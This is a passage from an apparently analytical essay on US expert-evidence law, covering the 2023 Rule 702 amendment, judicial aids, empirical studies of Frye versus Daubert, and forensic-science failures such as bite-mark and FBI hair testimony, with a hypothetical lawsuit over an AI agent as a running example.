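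After the amendment, many courts still treated the sufficiency of an expert's data, and whether the expert had applied the method properly, as questions of weight for the jury. Daniel Capra, the law professor who has drafted for the evidence committee since 1996, thinks *Daubert* itself was partly to blame because judges of every view could find "language" in it to support them (Capra 2024, *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*). Judges who liked to admit experts quoted Blackmun's remark that cross-examination is the way to challenge "shaky but admissible" evidence, though he meant evidence that had already passed the test. The standard of proof was in a footnote to the opinion and in a long committee note, so a judge who read only the rule would not have found it.

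The amendment that took effect on December 1, 2023 added the standard of proof to the rule's text, which now requires the side offering an expert to show "the court that it is more likely than not" that each requirement is met. The final requirement used to be that the expert had applied the method reliably, but the current *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023) requires that the expert's "opinion reflects a reliable application" of it. If the hospital's engineer told the jury there was a 97 percent chance the agent was responsible, a judge could exclude that statement even after accepting her method, because her test does not support it.

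Lawyers disagree about how much the amendment changed. Lasker and Ebner (2023), writing from the defense side in *Time For Courts, Attorneys To Use Amended Evidence Rule*, say it corrects errors that had led many trial judges to "abdicate" their role. An article for plaintiffs' lawyers in Trial Magazine (2025) says judges gained no power they did not already have. The committee's note supports the magazine on the law, but the practical effect could still be large where judges had been admitting experts with little scrutiny. Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony* reports that the committee received more than 500 public comments. Capra noticed that many opponents complained that the change would end a presumption that experts are reliable. No such presumption existed, so he took their complaint as evidence that the amendment was necessary.

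The work took six years by Capra's count, about twice as long as the normal process. The committee spent part of that time on a proposal to bar experts from overstating their conclusions. The Justice Department, whose prosecutors rely on forensic witnesses, opposed it, and the committee settled for the milder wording about an opinion that "reflects" its method. Since 1996, Capra writes, only one amendment to the evidence rules has passed over the Department's objection. The committee can act without Congress, but it still has to deal with powerful interests, and it took thirty years for the point about proof to be moved from a footnote into the rule.

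### Help for judges

Judges can get help with this work. In a separate opinion in *Joiner*, Justice Stephen Breyer listed several kinds, including specially trained law clerks, pretrial conferences to narrow the scientific dispute, and court-appointed experts. He expected that, with such help, gatekeeping would "not prove inordinately difficult".

The most widely available help for judges is the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which explains how fields such as epidemiology, statistics and DNA analysis work. It first appeared in 1994, and the Federal Judicial Center now produces it jointly with the National Academies. The manual can have a lot of influence, even though neither side can cross-examine it. Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, says in Eos' *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges* (2026) that she used it "to supplement, and sometimes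 to supplant, what the lawyers were telling me".

It also means that who writes the manual matters. The fourth edition came out in December 2025, the first update since 2011, with new chapters on computer science, AI and climate science. On January 29, 2026, a group of Republican state attorneys general demanded that the Center withdraw the climate chapter, which they called advocacy. The Center's director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, told them in a one-sentence letter on February 6 that it had done so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026). The National Academies kept the chapter on their website until August, when they took it down while they reviewed how it had been produced. They said the review did not concern the validity of climate science.

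In *Judicial Science Manual Under Fire*, the defense lawyers Goldberg and Appel (2026) complain more broadly that scientists with ties to plaintiffs' lawyers drafted parts of the new edition. Conflicts of interest are a fair concern in a book that judges treat as neutral. But the chapter had been through anonymous peer review by scientists and judges, and the Center dropped it within about a week of receiving the letter. A future chapter on AI risk could face the same pressure from developers or politicians.

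Rule 706 lets a judge appoint an expert who works for the court rather than either side. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal trial judges for a 1993 Federal Judicial Center report and found that only about one in five had ever appointed one, and about half of those had done so just once. Many judges regarded it as an extraordinary step and were reluctant to interfere with a contest that belongs to the parties. The survey predates *Daubert*, so it can't show whether the new duty to assess reliability made judges more willing to appoint experts.

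The best-known use of this power came in the litigation over silicone breast implants. Thousands of women said the implants had caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing the federal cases from Alabama, appointed a panel of four scientists, one each from immunology, epidemiology, toxicology and rheumatology. They reported in late 1998 that the evidence did not show that implants caused these diseases. The panel gave judges around the country a neutral answer that no single trial could have produced, but it came after the largest manufacturer, Dow Corning, had filed for bankruptcy in 1995. Such panels remain rare, understandably, since this one took about two years. In that time, developers would release and replace several generations of AI models.

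### Where Congress had to act

Congress passed the evidence rules as a statute, which became law in January 1975. The federal changes described here followed without another congressional vote. Ars Technica's *After Republican complaints, judicial body pulls climate advice* (2026) notes that Congress had also created the Federal Judicial Center by statute, but Congress did not have to approve the Manual.

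| Change | Who made it | What Congress had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rules 702 and 706 (1975) | Congress, working from the judiciary's draft | Pass a statute |
| *Daubert*, *Joiner* and *Kumho Tire* (1993–1999) | The Supreme Court, in private lawsuits | Nothing |
| Amendments to Rule 702 (2000 and 2023) | The rules committees and the Supreme Court | Nothing, though it could have blocked them |
| *Reference Manual* (from 1994) | The Federal Judicial Center | Nothing |
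| Breast implant panel (1996) | One trial judge | Nothing |

This is a good record for incremental adaptation, but all of it concerned evidence in existing lawsuits. Judges and committees were refining a power that Congress had confirmed in the 1975 rules, and did not have to create a new duty for anyone outside the courtroom.

### The states that kept Frye

States don't have to follow a ruling on a federal rule, but most have since adopted *Daubert* or something close to it. The states usually counted as still requiring general acceptance under *Frye* are California, Illinois, Minnesota, New York, Pennsylvania and Washington. A few others, such as Virginia, follow tests of their own. Several of the *Frye* states are among the most populous, so a large share of Americans live where a judge must still ask whether the relevant field accepts a method. The hospital's engineer might be allowed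 to testify in a federal court in Los Angeles but not in a state court nearby.

States have switched to the *Daubert* test in different ways. Maryland's highest court adopted it in 2020, while Missouri's legislature did so by statute in 2017. Florida's legislature wrote the test into the state's evidence code in 2013, but the Florida Supreme Court struck the change down in 2018 in *DeLisle v. Crane*, holding that it intruded on the court's power to make procedural rules. Seven months later, after new justices had replaced several who retired, the court adopted the same test itself.

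## What the Daubert test changed in civil cases

Researchers have tried to measure whether the choice between *Frye* and *Daubert* affects lawsuits by studying the federal courts' switch in 1993 and later switches by individual states. Federal judges almost certainly became stricter after 1993. The evidence on the states is much weaker, and two teams using the same court records reached opposite conclusions.

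### Federal judges after 1993

Lawyers and judges argued about reliability more after *Daubert*. Risinger (2000), in *Navigating Expert Reliability*, found only 17 civil opinions by federal trial judges that cited *Frye* in the six years before *Daubert*, and 584 civil opinions on expert reliability in a period of the same length afterward. Criminal opinions rose too, but only from 12 to 65. The comparison exaggerates the change, because *Frye* was mostly a criminal rule and a judge who excluded a civil expert before 1993 had little reason to cite it. The counts also don't measure how often each side won.

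In *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases*, a study for the research institution RAND, Dixon and Gill (2002) recorded how judges ruled on challenges to expert evidence in 399 federal trial court opinions from January 1980 to June 1999. They found the opinions in Westlaw, a commercial legal database. After *Daubert*, judges examined reliability more often and excluded a larger share of the challenged evidence. That share fell again a few years later.

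Dixon and Gill thought the exclusion rate declined because lawyers adapted, by offering better evidence or dropping evidence that would fail. That is plausible, but the rate would fall whether lawyers found more careful toxicologists or turned away sick clients because the research was thin. Turning a client away removes the case from the data without improving the evidence, and the client may have been right about the cause. Dixon and Gill acknowledged that they could not tell whether closer scrutiny led to better outcomes.

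Westlaw also lacks many opinions on expert evidence. DaubertTracker, a later database that draws on docket sheets and court websites as well, held more than 219,000 such opinions when researchers sampled it recently, over 130,000 of which were in neither Westlaw nor its main competitor. Judges may write up difficult or unusual rulings more often than routine ones.

The Federal Judicial Center avoided this problem by surveying federal trial judges in 1991 and again in 1998, with many identical questions (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002, *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony*). Each judge described their most recent civil trial with expert witnesses. Usable answers came from 335 judges in 1991 and 303 in 1998, and then from 302 of the lawyers in the 1998 trials. Judges were more likely in 1998 than in 1991 to examine expert testimony before trial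 and to limit or exclude it. The lawyers' answers were consistent with this.

Judges cited unreliability, the ground that *Daubert* made famous, for only 18 percent of the exclusions in the survey (Jurs and DeVito, 2013, *The Stricter Standard*). The questionnaire's other options included irrelevance and a lack of qualifications, which judges could have used before 1993. *Daubert* may have prompted judges to look harder at experts and then exclude them on familiar grounds.

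Only about half the judges answered the survey in 1998. Krafka and her colleagues compared early and late replies and contacted 21 judges who had not answered. They found no sign that the missing judges differed from those who answered, though they did not regard this as conclusive. I worry more that the survey covered only trials. If a judge excludes a plaintiff's only expert and ends the case, there is no trial to describe, so the survey misses the cases in which *Daubert* mattered most.

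The trials that took place looked much the same in both years. The average number of experts per trial fell slightly, from 4.80 to 4.31. Scientific specialists such as chemists and toxicologists made up about 8 percent of experts in each survey, while around 40 percent came from medicine and mental health. Economists were the most common single type of expert. Blackmun's factors fit a chemist's experiment much better than an economist's estimate of lost wages, so judges had to adapt them for most of the witnesses they saw.

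### Measuring strictness by where defendants want to be

State courts hear most injury suits, and their trial judges' rulings are rarely published. Cheng and Yoon (2005), in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, therefore looked for a decision that defendants make early, on the record, with their own money at stake.

Suppose the hospital in the invented case sues in an Illinois court, where *Frye* applies, and the developer is a California company. Because the parties come from different states, the developer can move the case to federal court, a step called removal, if it acts within 30 days and the hospital claims more than $75,000. The federal judge will apply Illinois law on liability but federal rules on evidence, so *Daubert* replaces *Frye*. If defense lawyers think *Daubert* keeps out more plaintiffs' experts, they should remove more cases from *Frye* states. Once a state adopts *Daubert*,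 that reason disappears and removals should fall.

Cheng and Yoon first compared Connecticut, which switched from *Frye* to *Daubert* in May 1997, with New York, which kept *Frye*. For each year from 1994 to 2000, they divided the number of tort cases (suits over wrongful injury) that defendants removed to federal court by the number that plaintiffs filed in state court. In Connecticut, the rate was 0.35 percent in 1994 and 0.31 percent in 2000. In five New York counties, it rose from 0.49 to 0.82 percent. They found no statistically significant change in Connecticut relative to New York.

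They then compared 16 states over the same seven years, allowing for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year. Following *Daubert* changed a state's removal rate by about five thousandths of a percentage point. They concluded that the choice between the tests probably makes no practical difference. They thought *Daubert* had its effect by alerting judges everywhere to bad science, including judges in states that formally kept *Frye*.

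The study can't support a conclusion that firm. Its 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the removal rate ran from a fall of 0.18 percentage points to a rise of 0.17. The average removal rate in *Frye* states was about 0.78 percent, so *Daubert* could have cut or raised removals by about a fifth, or had no effect. Most of the cases in the data also had no scientific dispute or could never have gone to federal court, and including them would hide a real effect in the few cases where the test mattered.

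The money came partly from a trust that a court order created in the breast implant litigation, where Judge Pointer appointed his panel of scientists. Such trusts usually pay for work that benefits all the plaintiffs. Readers should know about this funding, although it is hard to see how a finding of no difference would have served those plaintiffs.

### The same records, the opposite answer

Jurs and DeVito thought the result was odd and went back to the same databases, which covered almost four million tort suits from 1990 to 2000. They concluded that defense lawyers do treat *Daubert* as the stricter test. Their main results, with removed cases as a share of two different totals, were:

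| Change | Removed cases as a share of | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal courts adopt *Daubert* (13 *Frye* states) | Tort suits in federal court | 25.9% | 32.7% |
| Federal courts adopt *Daubert* (13 *Frye* states) | Tort suits filed in state court | 0.45% | 0.53% |
| State courts adopt *Daubert* (5 states, compared with 8 that kept *Frye*) | Tort suits in federal court | 30.3% | 25.1% |
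| State courts adopt *Daubert* (5 states, compared with 8 that kept *Frye*) | Tort suits filed in state court | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Jurs and DeVito accused Cheng and Yoon of three errors, the most serious of which concerns the data. Even after trying various adjustments, Jurs and DeVito could reproduce only 39 percent of the removal rates in the national study, which is a good reason to distrust the exact figures in the earlier paper.

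Jurs and DeVito's complaint about the choice of states is weaker. They argued that including Arkansas and Oregon, which had a test like *Daubert* before the federal courts did, mixed two opposite effects that could cancel out. But Cheng and Yoon's statistical model used only the years from 1994 on, when neither state changed its test, so the two states could serve only as part of the comparison group.

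The remaining dispute is about sample size. Cheng and Yoon had one removal rate per state per year, 110 in all. Jurs and DeVito turned the rates back into individual lawsuits, with one row for each case, marked as removed or not. This made a large difference for Connecticut and New York. With yearly rates, they estimated that *Daubert* had cut Connecticut's removal rate by 0.14 percentage points, but a gap at least that large would turn up about a third of the time if the rule had no effect (p = 0.33). With one row per lawsuit, the estimate was nearly the same, at 0.13 points, but the p-value dropped to 0.006.

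That improvement is mostly an illusion, because a million lawsuits from two places still cover only one state changing its rule once. If something else happened in New York in 1998, such as a wave of suits against out-of-state manufacturers, it would affect thousands of lawsuits together, and the calculation would count them as thousands of independent pieces of evidence. Jurs and DeVito cite a 2004 paper by Marianne Bertrand and colleagues, *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, which warns that comparisons of this kind can badly overstate their certainty.

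The estimate comes from a change in New York. By Jurs and DeVito's figures, Connecticut's average removal rate barely moved after it switched to *Daubert*, from 0.326 to 0.318 percent, while New York's rose from 0.58 to 0.71 percent. *Daubert* explains the difference only if Connecticut's rate would otherwise have risen as much as New York's.

The figures on federal courts have a different problem. Every federal court switched on the same day in 1993, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, and anything else that increased removals during the 1990s would look like an effect of *Daubert*. Jurs and DeVito's theory predicts that removals would rise after 1993 both in *Frye* states, where defendants would now want to leave state court, and in Arkansas and Oregon, where they would no longer have a reason to stay. A general upward trend would fit both predictions.

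The share of federal cases that were removed from state court also depends on where plaintiffs file. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 federal tort suits, defendants removed 259 and plaintiffs filed the other 741 in federal court. If *Daubert* had led 208 of those plaintiffs to file in state court instead, and those suits had stayed there, the removed share would have risen from 25.9 to 32.7 percent without any defendant acting differently. This can't be the whole explanation, because removals also rose as a share of state filings, though by much less.

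Jurs and DeVito are probably right that defense lawyers came to prefer federal court, since their result fits the RAND study and the judges' survey. Their evidence that a state's own switch to Daubert matters is fragile. The effect appears in federal filings under one type of statistical model, but not under a simpler model or in state filings. They suspected that the effect was too small to detect among so many irrelevant suits, which may be true. But both teams measured what defense lawyers believed about judges, and neither examined any rulings.

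### What changed inside the states

If *Daubert* makes weak experts less worth hiring, lawyers in states that adopt it should start hiring different experts. Helland and Klick tested this in *Does Anyone Get Stopped at the Gate?* by comparing the observable characteristics of experts retained in a large set of state court cases. They found very little evidence that adopting *Daubert* changed those characteristics.

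This counts against the hopeful reading of the RAND results, in which lawyers adapted by finding better experts. It doesn't refute that reading, because the RAND opinions were federal and because the same expert can do more careful work. Credentials are also a poor guide to quality. Judges twice excluded the eight experts in the Bendectin case, who had impressive credentials.

Delaware adopted *Daubert* in 1999, and some people feared that hearings on experts would slow its courts. The National Center for State Courts examined civil filings there and interviewed 20 lawyers and 13 judges. As Jurs and DeVito describe the 2006 study, judges screened experts more actively, but the Center found no "excessive or unnecessary cost or delay" and called the overall impact minimal compared with the original fears. Judges often excluded part of an expert's testimony instead of all of it, and more cases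 ended without a trial. Thirty-three interviews in one small state are thin evidence, especially since the interviewees were describing a system they ran or worked in. Still, the study offers some reassurance that courts could examine technical claims about AI without severe delays.

### Did the judges understand the test?

One possible reason the choice of test made so little difference is that judges in *Daubert* states kept asking the *Frye* question. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues, surveyed 400 state judges, 205 from *Daubert* states and 195 from *Frye* states. Ninety-one percent supported the gatekeeping role, but the judges disagreed about how *Daubert* had changed it. About a third thought the Supreme Court meant to raise the bar for expert evidence, 23 percent thought it meant to lower it, 36 percent thought it meant to do neither, and the rest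 were unsure.

Cheng and Yoon report that the surveyed judges found general acceptance the most useful Daubert factor and had a "strikingly poor understanding" of falsifiability and error rate. Krafka and colleagues write that the same survey showed considerable confusion about how to apply the new standards. Cheng and Yoon note that general acceptance also played a critical role in the federal rulings that Dixon and Gill studied.

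Rehnquist had predicted roughly this trouble. The survey covers state judges, so it doesn't directly contradict Blackmun's confidence in federal judges, but it makes that confidence look optimistic. It also tested judges outside the courtroom, and a judge who can't define falsifiability in an interview may do better after two days of hearing experts explain why a particular study could or couldn't have failed.

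Misunderstanding error rates seems more dangerous, because the mistake is easy to make and hard to notice. A judge who hears that the hospital's engineer is wrong 3 percent of the time might admit her testimony without asking how many of the deletions agents made. Judges in cases about AI systems will see many error rates like this, often from tests that the developer designed.

If judges relied on general acceptance under both tests, switching tests could not have changed much. Cheng and Yoon concluded that reformers should spend less effort on the wording of tests and more on teaching judges about science. They also suggested that appeals courts review rulings on scientific evidence more strictly, because trial judges with wide discretion can apply almost any test as they prefer.

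### Which judge, and which party

Researchers have found signs of that discretion. Helland's *The Role of Ideology in Judicial Evaluations of Experts* followed plaintiffs' experts through a series of lawsuits in which several judges ruled on the same person. Comparing each expert's results across cases controls for whatever stays constant about the testimony, including its quality. The judge's ideology still played an important part in whether the expert was allowed to testify. I find this the most troubling result in the literature because the science stayed nearly the same while the judges changed.

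The Searle Civil Justice Institute's *Timing and Disposition of Daubert Motions in Federal District Courts* (2015) examined motions to exclude experts. According to Mondaq's (2016) summary, tort suits made up just over half of the cases in the study but only 30 percent of the federal civil caseload, and the motions' success rate depended mainly on which side filed them.

The most recent figures come from a random sample of 811 rulings by federal trial judges between 2015 and 2018. The sample was drawn from DaubertTracker and includes some criminal cases. Sociologists ranked the parties' capacity to litigate on an eight-step scale, with individuals at the bottom, businesses in the middle and the federal government at the top. They adjusted for area of law, region, the judge's gender and which side the expert was on.

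When the parties were equal in status, judges denied the motion to exclude an expert a little over half the time and granted it in full less than a quarter of the time. (The published description gives 52 percent as the overall share granted in full, but the model's predictions make sense only if that is the share denied.) A party with the greatest status advantage had a 35 percent chance of completely excluding the other side's expert, compared with 13 percent for a party with the greatest disadvantage.

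These averages combine results that differed sharply by the judge's ideology, which the researchers estimated from the appointing president and, in some cases, the home-state senators. Before the most conservative judges, each step up in relative status lowered the chance of a denial by about 7 percentage points. Before the most liberal judges, each step raised it by about 6 points, which favored the weaker party.

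The researchers, with good reason, did not claim to have shown cause and effect. Large companies can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones they expect to win, and they know who the judge is before they choose. They may also win more motions because they hire better experts or pick weaker targets. Helland's method handles that objection better because it compares rulings on the same witness.

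All these data predate the 2023 amendment to Rule 702. Its effect will be hard to measure because, like Daubert in 1993, it took effect in every federal court on one day. States that copy the new wording at different times will allow better comparisons. Researchers would also have to count the motions that lawyers no longer bother to file.

### Who bears the cost

Critics say that *Daubert* keeps injured people from getting a hearing. In a drug or chemical case, a plaintiff whose expert is excluded usually loses, while a defendant whose expert is excluded can still argue that the plaintiff has not proved enough. Henry Miller made the critics' case in a 2005 New York bar journal article, *The Daubert Debacle*, predicting that lawyers for manufacturers would head for federal court and "make as many Daubert motions as they can".

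A strict test would hurt plaintiffs more than defendants even if every judge applied it evenly, because plaintiffs rely more on experts. In the 1998 survey of judges, plaintiffs had experts in 92 percent of the trials and defendants in 79 percent, and plaintiffs in tort cases called about three experts for every two that defendants called. Judges do not seem to apply the test evenly. Risinger found that when plaintiffs challenged the defendants' experts in civil cases, the defendants usually won. Cheng and Yoon thought the states' choice of test made little difference, but they still called the effect of *Daubert* in federal courts "decidedly pro-defendant".

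Defenders of the test answer that many of these suits should fail. An expert with good credentials and a weak theory can frighten a company into paying, and its customers bear the cost. They can point to the Bendectin suits, where the published human studies favored the company. On this view, too many judges still admit experts without enough scrutiny. The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform (2021) complained that some judges had not changed their approach, and that others felt compelled to admit unreliable testimony because their appeals courts tended to reverse exclusions.

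Both sides have funded work on this question. The Institute is an arm of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, and the paper's author works for Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies in these suits. The Pound Civil Justice Institute, which has close ties to the trial lawyers who represent plaintiffs, brought 126 judges from 35 states to Seattle in 2006 to discuss which test state courts should use, according to its *Report of the 2006 Forum for State Appellate Court Judges*. I give more weight to the surveys by the Federal Judicial Center, which works for the courts.

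The rise in exclusions supports the critics' claim that *Daubert* put a new obstacle in front of plaintiffs. The later fall gives the defenders some support if it happened because lawyers brought better evidence, though Helland and Klick saw little sign of better experts in the states. The two sides disagree mainly about how many of the excluded experts were right, and none of these studies measures that, although researchers could. If a judge excluded an expert in 1996 for saying that a chemical causes a certain cancer, thirty years of further research may now show whether it does.

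Even that would miss the people who never sued. Experts are expensive, and so is defending their testimony at a hearing. A plaintiff's lawyer working for a share of the winnings has to pay for both in advance. A claim worth $100,000 may not be worth bringing if proving it costs $80,000, even if the science is sound. The hospital, with its lawyers and valuable records, could easily pay the engineer's fee, but a patient whose appointment the same agent canceled could not.

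## Forensic science in criminal trials, and where Congress stepped in

In criminal trials, the defendant is usually the side that can't afford an expert. Prosecutors can call police laboratory analysts, who testify as part of their job. Rule 702 covers these analysts just as it covers a toxicologist in a drug suit, so *Daubert* should have helped defendants keep weak science away from juries. But in *Navigating Expert Reliability*, Risinger found that defendants virtually always lost when they challenged the government's experts, while prosecutors usually won when they challenged a defendant's expert.

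Much of the weak science was pattern matching. An examiner compares evidence from the crime scene, such as a bite mark, hair, fingerprint or fired bullet, with a sample from the suspect and judges by eye whether they have the same source. These methods have little use outside criminal investigation, so few independent scientists had a reason to study them.

### Criminal appeals before and after Daubert

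A team of psychologists tested whether *Daubert* changed criminal appeals. They collected appellate opinions on expert testimony from the five and a half years on either side of the decision, including every suitable federal opinion and a random sample of state ones. Graduate students trained in both law and psychology coded 693 criminal cases. A state case counted as "after *Daubert*" only if the state had adopted the test.

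Appeals courts approved 67.8 percent of the experts before *Daubert* and 71.7 percent afterward, which was not a significant change. Judges noticed the decision, and the average discussion of it grew from 37 words per opinion in the earlier group of cases to 218 in the later one, while discussion of *Frye* shrank from 136 words to 23. But opinions in both periods averaged about seven words on error rates, because most never mentioned them. Only older considerations, such as whether the expert was qualified and would help the jury, reliably predicted the result.

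The team also found that trial judges had admitted 95.8 percent of the prosecution's experts in these cases and 7.8 percent of the defense's. The gap mostly reflects who appeals. Defendants appeal because a judge let in a prosecution expert or kept out one of theirs, and prosecutors generally can't appeal an acquittal. The appeals courts approved 85.1 percent of the prosecution's experts and 18.8 percent of the defense's, a shift of about 11 percentage points in the defendant's favor for each side's experts.

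The lack of change over time is better evidence, though it has limits too. About a third of the experts were describing police procedures, such as how drug dealers work, where an error rate would seldom come up. Trial judges admitted 66 percent of scientific experts in the earlier period and 50 percent in the later one, but the later period had only 50 such experts and the drop was not statistically significant.

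### What the exonerations revealed

Appeals show what judges allowed but not whether the experts were right, which DNA testing later showed in some old cases. According to Duke Law (2021), DNA testing had helped clear more than 350 people by August 2021, and prosecutors had used fingerprints, bite marks or other forensic analysis to convict more than half of them.

Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, identified 156 exonerated people whose trials had included forensic testimony for the prosecution, and obtained transcripts for 137. In 82 of those 137 trials, or 60 percent, at least one analyst misstated the scientific data or drew conclusions that no data supported. The 72 analysts responsible worked for 52 laboratories, practices or hospitals in 25 states, so a few bad analysts can't explain the result.

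| Type of analysis | Trials with testimony | Trials with invalid testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Blood typing (serology) | 100 | 57 |
| Hair comparison | 65 | 25 |
| Fingerprints | 13 | 1 |
| DNA | 11 | 3 |
| Bite marks | 6 | 4 |
| Soil | 6 | 0 |

Gary Dotson's case shows how the blood typing went wrong. An Illinois jury convicted him of rape in 1979. The state's analyst testified that Dotson and the man who left the semen both had type B blood, which 11 percent of white people have. He did not mention that the victim was also type B and that her fluids, mixed into the sample, could have hidden the man's type. The semen could therefore have come from any man. The victim later admitted that she had made up the accusation, and DNA testing excluded Dotson as the source.

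The chemistry of blood typing was sound and thoroughly tested, and researchers had published the frequency of each blood type, so the method would have passed under either *Frye* or *Daubert*. But the analyst's inference was wrong, and Garrett and Neufeld write that courts rarely review what an expert says after they have approved the method. Hair analysts had no comparable data. At Timothy Durham's trial, an analyst said that about 5 percent of people had hair of a particular reddish-yellow color, but nobody had measured this. An expert on AI could likewise claim too much from a good test or make up a number.

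Garrett and Neufeld warn that these trials were not typical. Nearly all involved sexual assault, most took place in the 1980s, and every defendant was innocent. So the transcripts can't show how common invalid testimony is. They also can't show that it caused the convictions, because juries almost always heard other evidence. Nor can they show how well *Daubert* works, since most of the trials came before it. Both authors had represented some of the exonerated people, and Neufeld helps run the Innocence Project, which seeks such exonerations. They put the transcripts online, so readers can check their judgments.

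### The FBI's hair examiners

After courts cleared three men whom FBI hair examiners had helped to convict, the Bureau and the Justice Department agreed to review the examiners' old cases, with the participation of the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). Their joint announcement, *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (NACDL, 2015), reports that the government had identified nearly 3,000 cases and reviewed about 500. Examiners' testimony had helped to incriminate the defendant in 268 trials, and it contained erroneous statements in 257 of them (96 percent). Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made such statements in testimony or reports. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death. The reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases, and nine of those 33 defendants had already been executed.

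The 96 percent figure counts overstatements, not false matches. A reviewer recorded an error if, for example, the examiner had claimed that a hair came from the defendant and nobody else, or had given odds without data. A 2002 FBI study is a better guide to false matches. It used DNA tests to check hairs that FBI examiners had matched under a microscope, and found that 11 percent came from different people. The Los Angeles Times (2015) noted that errors in testimony don't rule out other evidence of guilt. Juries could still have made good use of the 11 percent figure, but examiners presented matches to them as nearly certain.

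The damage probably went beyond the cases under review. Over 25 years the FBI trained several hundred state and local examiners, using some of the same flawed language, and the review did not cover their work.

### Two reports on validity

In 2009 the National Academy of Sciences published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a study Congress had requested. The committee concluded that no forensic method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to consistently connect a trace to one particular person or object. It doubted that courts would solve the problem, writing that judicial review by itself "will not cure the infirmities" of the field.

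The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised the White House, reviewed more than 2,000 papers for *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). It asked whether each method had foundational validity, meaning that controlled studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with a measured error rate low enough for its intended use. Where a method depends on an examiner's judgment, PCAST wanted "black-box" studies, in which many examiners compare many pairs of samples and only the researchers know the right answers. It did not accept experience, certification or codes of ethics as substitutes for such studies.

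PCAST found DNA analysis valid for samples from one person or a simple mixture of two. It also found fingerprint comparison valid, but with false-match rates that could be as high as 1 in 306 in one study and 1 in 18 in another. For firearms, it found only one well-designed study, which put the false-match rate at about 1 in 66, and it wanted more before it would call the method valid. Bite-mark analysis fell far short. False-match rates in the few studies were typically above 10 percent, and examiners could not even agree on whether an injury was a human bite. PCAST advised the government not to spend much money trying to improve the method.

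Blackmun had told judges in 1993 to consider error rates, and several were now available. The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents 2,500 district attorneys, disputed the logic of PCAST's report in a letter to President Obama. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said that her department would not adopt the report's recommendations on admissibility. PCAST (2017) responded to comments on its findings in an addendum but did not persuade the department.

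The prosecutors had a reasonable point about admissibility, since a jury could sensibly give some weight to a method that is wrong once in 66 comparisons. But jurors can take the error rate into account only if someone has measured it and told them what it is, and for decades no one had done either.

### Why judges kept admitting it

Bite-mark evidence began to gain acceptance with a 1975 California case, *People v. Marx*, in which three dentists matched a wound on a dead woman's nose to the defendant's teeth. The appeals court conceded that there was "no established science of identifying persons from bite marks", but allowed the testimony, reasoning that anyone could look at the models and photographs and judge the match. Other courts cited *Marx* as a precedent, later courts cited those courts, and eventually a judge could admit bite-mark evidence because earlier judges had. The National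 Academy committee describes a similar attitude to fingerprints in a 2003 federal appeals court ruling. The judges said they would welcome more research, but that excluding fingerprint evidence until it was done would "make the best the enemy of the good".

Precedent also made mistakes hard to undo. The Mississippi Supreme Court twice rejected Kennedy Brewer's challenges to bite-mark testimony by the dentist Michael West, and DNA testing later exonerated Brewer. In a University of Virginia article on the FBI review, Garrett calls the hair cases a "mass disaster" that courts could not correct on their own. He blames outdated precedents and the doctrine of finality, which makes it hard for convicted people to reopen old evidence.

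Defendants also lacked money. Defense experts testified in only 19 of the 137 trials that Garrett and Neufeld studied. These experts all gave valid testimony and often pointed out flaws in what the state's analysts had said, so the adversarial system could work when both sides had experts. But courts often refused to pay for defense experts. One expert, who was paid $100, correctly told a West Virginia jury that the semen could not have come from the defendant, but the jury convicted anyway. In Alabama, Anthony Ray Hinton spent almost 30 years on death row over a disputed bullet match. His lawyer had wrongly believed that the state would pay no more than $1,000 for an expert, and had hired one he knew to be weak.

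Many trial judges trusted police laboratories and left any doubts about their evidence to the jury. When one defense lawyer objected to a state analyst's false statistic, the judge answered, "That's something the jury will have to determine." The National Academy committee thought the system encouraged this, because a trial judge decides alone whether to admit evidence, often with little time and no scientific training, and appeals courts rarely overrule the decision. The committee noticed that appeals judges seemed more willing to second-guess such rulings in civil cases than in criminal ones. Most defendants plead guilty, so no judge screens the evidence against them.

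### Rulings since the reports

Courts have become less trusting of forensic evidence, though slowly and unevenly, and some were prompted by legislatures. In 2013 Texas passed a law that lets prisoners challenge a conviction when the science behind it has changed. In 2018 the state's highest criminal court used that law to clear Steven Chaney, whom a jury had convicted of murder based partly on bite-mark testimony.

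Courts have also limited testimony by firearms examiners. In 2023 Maryland's highest court ruled, four to three, that an examiner should not have told a jury that bullets came from the defendant's gun, because the studies supported, at most, a statement that the markings were consistent with it. The Oregon Court of Appeals went further in *State v. Adams* in 2025. It held that the trial judge should not have admitted an examiner's testimony at all, because prosecutors had not shown that the standard method of matching fired ammunition to a gun was scientifically valid.

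In April 2025 a Louisiana judge threw out the murder conviction of Jimmie Duncan, who had been on death row since 1998. The case had relied on bite-mark evidence that originated with Michael West, the dentist in Brewer's case. Duncan left prison on bail that November while the state appealed.

The same month, the New Jersey Supreme Court barred testimony in two prosecutions that shaking alone had injured a baby. Many pediatricians accept that diagnosis, but prosecutors had not shown that experts in biomechanics (the physics of how bodies move and break) accept it too. As with voiceprints, the court had to decide which experts counted as the field, and it chose the wider definition.

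These rulings help defendants, but the Oregon and Louisiana decisions came 16 years after the National Academy report. Other courts still admit firearms and bite-mark testimony, so whether a jury hears it depends on the state.

### DNA: one hearing, two committees and a statute

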